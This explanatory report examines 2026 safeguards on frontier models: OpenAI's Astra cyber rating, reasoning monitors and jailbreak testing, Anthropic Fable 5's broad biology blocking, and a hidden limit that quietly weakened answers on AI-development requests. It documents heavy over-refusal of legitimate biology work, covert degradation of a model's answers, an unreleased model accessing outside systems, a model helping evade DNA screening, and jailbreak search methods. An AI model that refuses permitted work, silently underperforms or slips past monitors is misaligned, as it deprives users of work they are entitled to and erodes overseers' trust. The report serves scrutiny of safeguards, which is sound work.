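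To test whether Astra met the bar for the Critical rating, OpenAI's experts had it attack a web browser and an operating-system kernel, with source code and standard tools but no hints. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the kernel within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's two successes against hardened systems both came in OpenAI's own tests, which leaves some doubt about whether it can break "many" such systems. The Critical rating may be cautious, but a rating that is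 too low would be more dangerous.

The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them while the model is still inside the company. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights), monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Workloads that did not comply had to stop until they did. OpenAI was cautious partly because an unreleased model had recently accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test. After that incident, in August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

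For the public release, OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. It also added a monitor in case Astra itself tried to break into something without instructions. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on all the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership then judged them sufficient for launch.

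The safeguards on the smaller models in the same family depended on their ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High in September and released them with the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. Two months later it rated GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to both (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

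Refusal training can distort the ratings because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% threshold OpenAI uses to indicate High capability. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 90%. Astra passed the High threshold on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution. For the four tests of Critical capability in biology, OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse. Neither version reached the Critical threshold.

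### What the tests contained and found

OpenAI built a deliberately difficult test for its misuse monitors. It contains borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases supplied by the company's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour too rare to find in real use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. The reasoning model did about as well on them as the one OpenAI used with GPT-5.5. A test with so many borderline cases can show whether a monitor has got worse, but not how often it will block ordinary users.

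SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards with BioTIER, a set of hazardous and harmless biology requests. The table compares SecureBio's results with those from OpenAI's tests of the model alone. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | What it contained | Safeguards tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, requests refused | Requests SecureBio thought the model should refuse | Safeguarded configuration | 66.2% | 82.9% |
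| BioTIER, requests allowed | Harmless biology requests | Safeguarded configuration | 99% | 95.3% |
| Biology refusals, severe | Synthetic, red-team and real prompts | Model alone | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Biology refusals, harmless | Synthetic, red-team and real prompts | Model alone | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Known jailbreaks, severe biology | Machine-written attacks on earlier GPT models | Model alone | 10.3% | 98.2% |
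| Known jailbreaks, cyber | Machine-written attacks on earlier GPT models | Model alone | 59.0% | 91.5% |

On BioTIER, the share of hazardous requests that got through fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10 to 47 per 1,000 harmless requests. BioTIER counts both outright blocks and answers that a panel of AI models judged to contain nothing of substance, so it's unclear from these figures which layer caused the changes. Refusal training probably contributed, since Astra on its own also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless biology questions.

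The jailbreak results overstate Astra's improvement over earlier models, because OpenAI's automated attackers generated the prompts to defeat those earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it had learned to recognise one attacker's style.

False positives in cybersecurity may be much more common. OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra with standard access completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small demonstration that a flaw is real. Defenders use these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but a criminal could use the same code.

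OpenAI also had automated attackers search for jailbreaks of Astra and its safeguards together. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for the tested model alone. The attackers could often read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders can't see. Older cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. The search for new techniques found jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them.

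Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they received feedback on which part of the system had blocked them. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the firms spent or how many queries they made, so their result can't be compared with Anthropic's bounties. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind.

### When the monitor hides a weak model

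SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a later test in which the model has to get dangerous sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. With the biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Ordinary users would not have noticed this failure. The model sometimes substituted a harmless sequence before helping with the evasion, but a user could apply the same methods to the dangerous one.

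The system refused 100% of the requests with the production safeguards on, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed a problem. But the model would have almost always helped an attacker who got past the classifiers, or an approved user for whom OpenAI had switched them off. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, four days after it received access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers, and released the model on November 17.

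Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after their resistance to jailbreaks declined. Retraining can weaken a safeguard that worked in the previous version, so a developer has to retest each layer with the others switched off.

### Editing a policy or retraining a classifier

OpenAI compares its reasoning model to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model it published in 2025 that reads a developer's written policy together with the content it judges. A developer who discovers a new form of misuse can add a paragraph to such a model's policy and apply it to the next request. Anthropic can edit its constitution just as quickly, but it then has to generate new examples and retrain the classifier before the change takes effect.

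The advantage is probably smaller in practice. OpenAI trained its monitor specifically for this task, so a large change to the taxonomy might also require new training. Editing the policy doesn't affect conversations that the topic classifiers fail to pass on, and adding a new subject would require a new topic classifier. Even a small edit needs testing, because the monitor may not apply the new wording as its writer intended.

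This flexibility requires more computation, because a reasoning model may write several hundred words before reaching a decision, while a trained classifier produces a score almost at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose the topic classifiers add 0.5% to the computation needed to run the main model, and the reasoning model adds 30% for each conversation it processes. If 10% of conversations reach the reasoning model, the total added is 0.5% + 0.10 × 30% = 3.5%. If only 2% reach it, the total falls to 1.1%. The added computation therefore depends heavily on the share of conversations escalated.

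A topic classifier escalates many harmless conversations by design, so any delay mainly affects biologists and security engineers, including those whose requests are eventually allowed. Anthropic's probe checks for harm from the start, which is harder than detecting a topic but can let most ordinary biology requests through immediately. The system Google DeepMind tested for Gemini saves even more computation, but its probe handles clear cases alone, so there is no second check to catch its confident mistakes.

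## Claude Fable 5's biology classifier: blocking most of a field, then narrowing the block

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all requests about biology and chemistry. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. In August the company narrowed the new block to let most everyday questions through, but it still blocked much professional research.

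### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that a narrow bioweapons filter might no longer be enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might use them for very risky research. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes two levels of capability. A model is CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5, the unrestricted version of Fable, as CB-1, like many earlier models. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this judgment much less clear than before.

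A narrow filter suits CB-1 because a developer can list the known weapons and the steps for making them. A team working on a new weapon might instead ask how a protein folds or how a virus avoids the immune system, and a vaccine laboratory could ask the same questions. To hinder the weapons team, a classifier has to cover a good deal of ordinary research.

The launch post illustrated the concern with a test on adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of an AAV's outer shell, and Mythos-class models estimated the probability that each would still assemble correctly. Anthropic scored the estimates by the chance that a randomly chosen working variant ranked above a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing would score 0.5. Using only their general knowledge of biology, the models beat ESM-2, a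 specialised model trained on protein sequences. The same skill could help someone design a better gene therapy or a more dangerous virus.

This result alone doesn't justify a new block. According to the system card, every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat ESM-2, including Opus 4.8, the model that answered Fable's blocked requests. Mythos 5 scored highest, but it stood out mainly when Anthropic supplied misleading training data from a different type of AAV, which lowered the earlier models' scores and barely affected Mythos 5's.

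Anthropic got its strongest evidence from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than any of the specialist teams. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But all six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. In other tests, experts found that the model rarely came up with anything new and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them.

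The classifier also can't stop everyone Anthropic worries about. The company concedes that a very capable state could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The broad block mainly hinders groups that have scientists and money but can't breach Anthropic's security.

### What the 95% figure hides

Anthropic's apps initially sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and, by August, to the newer Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers most biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. At launch, Anthropic said early data showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

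That figure could be accurate even if Fable were almost useless to biologists. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology and 95% of those trigger a fallback, while only 1% of other sessions do. The overall rate is then

0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0476,

or just under 5%. Counting sessions also hides how often a person is interrupted, since a session with ten fallbacks counts the same as a session with one. And a biologist who gives up on Fable and uses Opus from the start no longer adds to the fallback rate at all.

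Independent testing showed the same effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the model-testing company Vals AI scored Fable in two ways. Fable scored 75.14% on the company's overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable refused, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so at least 37.6% of the questions triggered a block.

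The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. On an index of economically useful tasks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, about 8% fell back, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, Fable refused about 35%.

### Blocked exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test, shows how far the block extended into ordinary teaching material. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each received all 120 questions through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer.

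Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus answered all 120. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Fable answered every question in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

The test was small, and the tester published it as a web report without formal review. The headline rate of 36% means little because it depends on which eight subjects the tester chose. The comparison between high-school biology and virology is also uncertain. Even if the classifier blocked both subjects equally often, the four questions that got through would all come from the same subject about one time in ten. But the classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so Fable almost certainly refused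 most high-school biology at the time. A classifier meant to block nearly the whole field would produce that result, so the test shows a very broad policy more than a malfunction.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on eight medical and biological benchmarks. Fable refused 1,945 questions on the six benchmarks below. The table gives Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered and Opus 4.8's accuracy on all questions.

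| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5, answered questions | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with images | 400 | 8.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
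| PathVQA | Tissue images | 171 | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% | Too few answers | 27.4% |

The last two columns don't compare the models on identical questions, but they give a rough idea of how much worse the answers get when Fable falls back to Opus. The difference is almost nothing for a student with a licensing-exam question, but it may be much larger for a specialist with a difficult case.

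The classifier allowed most of the medical questions, so it apparently distinguished patient care from basic science to some extent. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones.

RareBench doesn't fit this pattern. The task is plainly clinical: the model is given a patient's symptoms and must name the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the refused cases with a plainer prompt that no longer described the model as a clinical decision support system, and Fable still refused 1,011 of them. It answered the other 104, but it might have answered some of those on a second try with the original prompt, which the researchers ran only once.

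The refusal rate was highest, at 99.7%, for a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders, and was 48.8% for a collection that included many autoimmune diseases. Okonkwo and colleagues present these as rates for the original prompt, but the rates and case counts for all four collections add up to the totals of the second run. The difference between diseases is real, but it probably appeared only after the researchers reworded the prompt, because the original led to refusals in almost all cases.

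The researchers were also puzzled that none of their refused requests went to Opus, because the launch post had led them to expect that fallback. They had used the API, where developers have to set up the fallback themselves. A hospital that builds its own software on Fable could therefore get no answer after a false positive until someone adds the fallback to its code.

### The August revision

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then created new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research. It released the update on August 6 for its own apps and API, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow.

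In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected the largest improvement for everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, and for students learning biology. It also expected Fable to help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic said Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

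The 85% figure is an average too. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks a day before the update, 900 from patients and students and 100 from researchers. If the new classifier let through 850 of the 900 and none of the researchers' requests, fallbacks would fall by 85% and the researchers would notice no difference.

The announcement also gives no matching figure for false negatives. The same 85% could come from a classifier that separates harmful and harmless requests better, or from a higher threshold that misses more harmful ones. Anthropic says its classifier got better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and the detailed new rules make that plausible. The announcement would have been much more convincing if Anthropic had run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful and dual-use requests and published how many each missed.

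The missing figure is less worrying because Fable also launched with the older, narrower classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic kept those running unchanged, a mistake in the August revision would mainly let through requests about dual-use research, and the older classifiers would still screen requests for known weapons.

### What researchers found afterwards

On September 1, the day Fable 5.1 was released, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85% figure, this time for medical and biology questions on the new model. But LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested the model the same day and found that refusals were still the dominant pattern in 10,552 runs on biological research tasks. Fable refused all of the longest tasks and answered only 7 of 100 on one drug-development benchmark.

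Fable almost always refused work on how viruses escape immunity or how bacteria resist antibiotics, which matched Anthropic's stated concerns. It also refused less obviously risky work, such as assessing how a patient's genetic variants affect the response to a drug. It never refused tasks on laboratory species such as mice and zebrafish, and it readily wrote code for processing data. A researcher could therefore get help building an analysis and then be refused help interpreting human data.

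Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after Fable had started working, typically after it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. Users pay for the text Fable produced before the block and may have to redo the work with another model. On one benchmark, Fable refused 49.3% of tasks in a program called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code, so a refusal rate measured in one program may not hold in another.

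Vals AI also reported that refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, so it again used Opus models as fallbacks (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

Many of these refusals are not false positives by Anthropic's definition, which covers only blocks outside the classifier's intended scope. Dual-use research is inside that scope, so blocking a legitimate virologist's request counts as correct, although she would reasonably call it a false positive because her request was harmless. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in September that biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates while biologists still found Fable unusable.

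### Was a broad block better than a delay?

Anthropic defends the June launch by arguing that the alternative was to hold Fable back until the safeguards were more precise, which it says would have taken weeks or months. That estimate was reasonable, since the improved classifier arrived 58 days after the launch. A delay would have left programmers and lawyers without Fable, and biologists would have used Opus, as most of them had to do anyway. The broad block interrupted biologists' sessions and caused API requests to fail, so they were somewhat worse off than they would have been with a delay, but the earlier launch probably benefited everyone else much more.

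But Anthropic could also have written the detailed exceptions before the launch. It had released Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, to selected partners in April, and the revision took only several weeks. Its 2025 constitution for chemical weapons already explicitly allowed school chemistry. The new classifier had a harder task, because it had to recognise research biology in general, and each exception gives an attacker another kind of harmless request to imitate. Anthropic may also have needed real traffic to learn which harmless requests it was blocking. These reasons could justify mistakes near the boundary, such as blocking a student's question about how viruses enter cells, but they are much weaker for a question about giraffes. Anthropic's comparison is a good argument against delaying Fable, but it doesn't show that the block had to be so broad.

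Researchers had complained about overcautious models even before Fable. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that models that refuse by default disrupt legitimate research and reduce biologists' trust in AI tools. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, users reported after Fable's launch that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task. The blocks also cost Anthropic some business. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

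Anthropic replies that it expected the frustration and accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also argues that a researcher's good intentions are hard to verify from a request. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom. Someone planning an attack could describe their own work in the same terms.

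This argument for blocking some dual-use work is strong when Anthropic knows nothing about the user, but weaker when the user belongs to a known laboratory, because Anthropic can then check who is asking and why. At launch the company promised to remove the biology safeguards for a small number of researchers, and its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved professionals looser safeguards. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of dual-use biology on the ordinary Fable models, including Fable 5.2, and advises against using them for professional research.

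## The hidden limit on AI-development requests in Claude Fable 5

Fable still answered requests about building frontier language models, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective on them and at first didn't tell users when this happened. Biologists using Fable in Anthropic's apps, by contrast, could see when a safeguard had moved them to a weaker model. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit on page 13 of the 319-page system card, and AI researchers objected within hours. The next evening the company promised to make the safeguard visible.

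### Three ways to weaken an answer

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, quotes the original passage in full. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed a new model its first, enormous body of text), the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. It named three methods:

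- Prompt modification changes the text the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction to answer only in general terms.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's activations while it works. This pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, such as towards vaguer answers.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In one common form, a layer with 16.8 million weights gets an add-on of about 65,000, which a developer could switch on only for flagged requests.

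Anthropic listed these as examples and didn't specify which it had used. It expected Claude to remain helpful and behave almost normally, except that it would be worse at this one kind of work. That was apparently hard to achieve. In the revised card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show signs of distress. The version it launched did not increase those signs.

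### How much traffic it affected

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. News reports repeated the first figure correctly, but it doesn't show what share of those organisations' requests would be affected. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening its responses to about 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they were heavy users who sent 3% of all traffic, the share would be 1%.

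Outsiders couldn't check the estimate because the safeguard left no visible sign. Anthropic removed the estimate when it revised the card. The estimate doesn't apply to the visible replacement, which the company expected to produce more false positives.

### The separate distillation classifier

Fable also launched with a classifier against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival could do this without mentioning AI development, for example by collecting Fable's answers to a million questions about law, cooking and algebra. The limit on AI-development requests is meant for users who want the advice itself, such as an engineer who asks how to spread a training run over 10,000 chips.

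In its launch post, Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to distil Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries. It worried that the copies would have nearly the same abilities and no adequate safeguards. Requests that the distillation classifier flagged went to Opus 4.8, and the user was told.

The hidden limit weakened Fable 5 but did not switch users to another model. The original card stated that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Press accounts often confused the limit with rerouting. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted some requests to a lesser model, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* described the hidden safeguard in much the same way.

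| | Distillation classifier | AI-development safeguard at launch | AI-development safeguard after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Attempts to copy Claude's abilities from its answers | Requests for help building frontier language models | Requests for help building frontier language models |
| Who answers in the apps | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, made less effective | Opus 4.8 |
| Does the user get a notice? | Yes | No | Yes |

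The launch post made the confusion worse. In it, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas Fable's classifiers covered, and promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. The hidden safeguard didn't break that promise because it involved no fallback, but a customer who read only the post would have concluded that Anthropic always told users when it limited Fable.

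### The reversal

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected on the day of the launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible cybersecurity and biology filters, even if they were frustrating, but he couldn't understand why AI research hadn't received the same treatment.

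Late on Wednesday, June 10, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that API customers would get a refusal with a reason. In a statement to Goldman (2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), a spokesperson apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic published the revised system card on June 11, two days after the launch.

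The restriction stayed, and Lambert remained unhappy about it. But he wrote afterwards, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, that Anthropic's silence about it had reduced his trust in the company more than an open restriction would have. He could now test Fable in his own work and see whether it was restricted.

### What an attacker learns from a visible block

Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the safeguard. When blocks are visible, an attacker can see immediately whether a prompt got past the classifier, and can keep changing it until it does. Britain's AI Security Institute had recently automated this process with a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which evolves prompts based on whether the classifier flags them. The method found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

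A hidden safeguard gives an attacker a much weaker signal than a visible block, which can be detected with one attempt per prompt. Suppose Fable solves 60% of the attacker's test problems at full strength and 40% when weakened. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling the two apart takes about 95 attempts in each condition. Testing 1,000 variations of a prompt would then take roughly 95,000 attempts instead of 1,000, although a clever search could need fewer.

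Some AI-development work is easier to grade than that. An engineer who asks for faster training code can time the code he gets. He may not know how fast Fable's best code would have been, but he can compare what he received with code from Opus 4.8. If Fable's is no faster, he has reason to be suspicious.

When Anthropic reversed course, it explained that a visible safeguard is easier to probe, so it needs a wider safety margin and blocks more harmless requests. In the statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that hidden safeguards could be narrow and ready quickly, with very few false positives. Visible ones would take longer and produce more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

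Users began testing the limit at once. One interpretability researcher, who studies how models work internally, reported that Fable helped him as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used "improve". He was probably joking, but a rival laboratory could search systematically for wordings that avoid the limit.

### What it costs an honest user

An honest user needs as many queries as an attacker to detect the hidden limit. An academic who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem was too hard for Fable or Anthropic had weakened the model, and she is unlikely to ask 95 times to find out, though a well-funded rival might. Hiding the safeguard therefore slows down a large automated search, but it leaves ordinary researchers less able to protect themselves than the companies Anthropic was worried about.

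The hidden limit could also spoil research about the model. Critics feared that academics would no longer be able to benchmark Fable properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. For example, if a university group tested how well Fable designs training systems and measured 40% when the true figure was 60%, its paper would understate how much AI can speed up AI research. Anthropic gave that risk as its reason for the safeguard.

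Much safety research is also close to the boundary, because it involves training models or examining their internals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that when its author asked friends in the field whether their work would trigger the safeguard, almost none could say, and they were reluctant to use Fable at all.

Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct. Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable "What is protein?" on the Wednesday and was switched to Opus, but the same question got a normal answer a day later. Users who notice such an error can report it. Under the hidden safeguard, they wouldn't have known there was an error to report, and Anthropic could have widened the safeguard's scope while outsiders noticed at most a vague decline in quality. One commenter on the essay said he was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning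 paper, and the work was good enough that he wouldn't have known without the notice.

thezvi weighs the two designs by counting the people who worry as well as the people affected. A visible downgrade on 0.3% of requests, ten times Anthropic's estimate for the hidden one, would do less damage than a hidden one that left users suspicious about 3% of their requests. Those numbers are only illustrative, but the argument is persuasive. A visible false positive usually costs the user the difference between Fable and Opus, while suspicion can spread to any odd answer about machine learning.

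He also points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, mostly through training. But training changes the model for everyone, so an outside tester's results apply to other users too. A hidden safeguard that switches on for particular requests may give a tester and a customer different versions of the model without their knowing it.

If hiding works so well against jailbreaks, one might expect Anthropic to use it for cybersecurity, where the danger is greater. The essay's author asks why it doesn't but gives no answer. One good reason is the harm a hidden false positive could do. A hospital's engineer might ask Fable to check a server for flaws, receive a deliberately poor search that found none, and leave the server exposed. With a visible fallback, she would at least know to check again with another tool.

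### Safety or competition

Anthropic said it imposed the limit because Fable might help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the broader concern that automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and that rapid progress in AI research could create many further risks. The terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the companies most willing to break them. thezvi reports that Anthropic later named foreign adversaries as the main target.

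Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the hidden limit "secret sabotage". According to Goldman, he said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI laboratories had exaggerated safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. The timing also made Anthropic look worse, because the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public.

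Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had the policy backwards. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), he proposed that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access. The frontier would then "by definition" stop advancing, and no company would gain a dangerous advantage. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down; he was describing what he thought a company with Anthropic's stated fears should do.

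Howard's conclusion isn't true by definition, because the second-best laboratory could use the best model to build a better one, and the frontier would advance under a new leader. Anthropic could also reply that stopping alone would help less careful companies catch up. It had made a similar argument in a June 4 essay, which favoured having an option to slow AI development, but only if the slowdown was coordinated worldwide, the Center for AI Safety reported. Still, Howard identified a real weakness in the safeguard, which could slow Anthropic's rivals without slowing Anthropic, the company that was ahead, because its own staff went on using the unrestricted model for research.

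Anthropic also had weaker evidence of danger for AI development than for cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 could write working exploits. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones, and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. A smaller speed-up could still matter to a rival, so these findings don't contradict the decision to limit requests, but they make it harder to explain why the company couldn't wait for a visible classifier.

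The safeguard's design fits a commercial purpose better than the safety purpose of keeping dangerous technology from careless developers, though the safety purpose is legitimate and the two can coincide. The safeguard covers help with frontier development regardless of how good the developer's own safeguards are, and the measures appear in the revised card under a heading that includes the words "competitive use safeguards". A safeguard aimed mainly at careless developers would have made exceptions for researchers who posed little risk. Lambert asked for a programme that would give academics and nonprofit researchers unrestricted access once Anthropic had verified their identities. Anthropic had promised some biologists similar access on the day it launched Fable, but its launch announcement offered AI researchers nothing comparable.

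## The Amazon report and the June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic took Fable offline for all users for nearly three weeks. Much of the dispute concerned how serious the jailbreak was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure.

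### What the cyber classifier blocked

Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards, can carry out several stages of an attack by itself, from scouting a network to moving between machines. Anthropic therefore designed Fable's cyber classifier to cover offensive work in general as well as the writing of exploits. In early July, after Fable's return, Anthropic published a detailed list that sorts requests into four groups:

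| Group | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
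| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Defenders also use some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, in their regular work. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they help attackers much more than defenders. In the high-risk group, the same act can be a crime or a paid job depending on who does it and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't determine from the conversation.

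The rule on finding flaws is especially hard to apply. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that any current model would notice, so that someone can fix them, but wants to block answers that reveal flaws only Fable could find. Two engineers could send identical requests to check their programs for security problems, even if one program contains the first kind of flaw and the other contains the second. The classifier therefore has to estimate from the answer how hard the flaw was to find. It will inevitably block some answers it should allow and allow some it should block. The Amazon finding was close to the boundary between the two kinds of flaw.

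### The tests before launch

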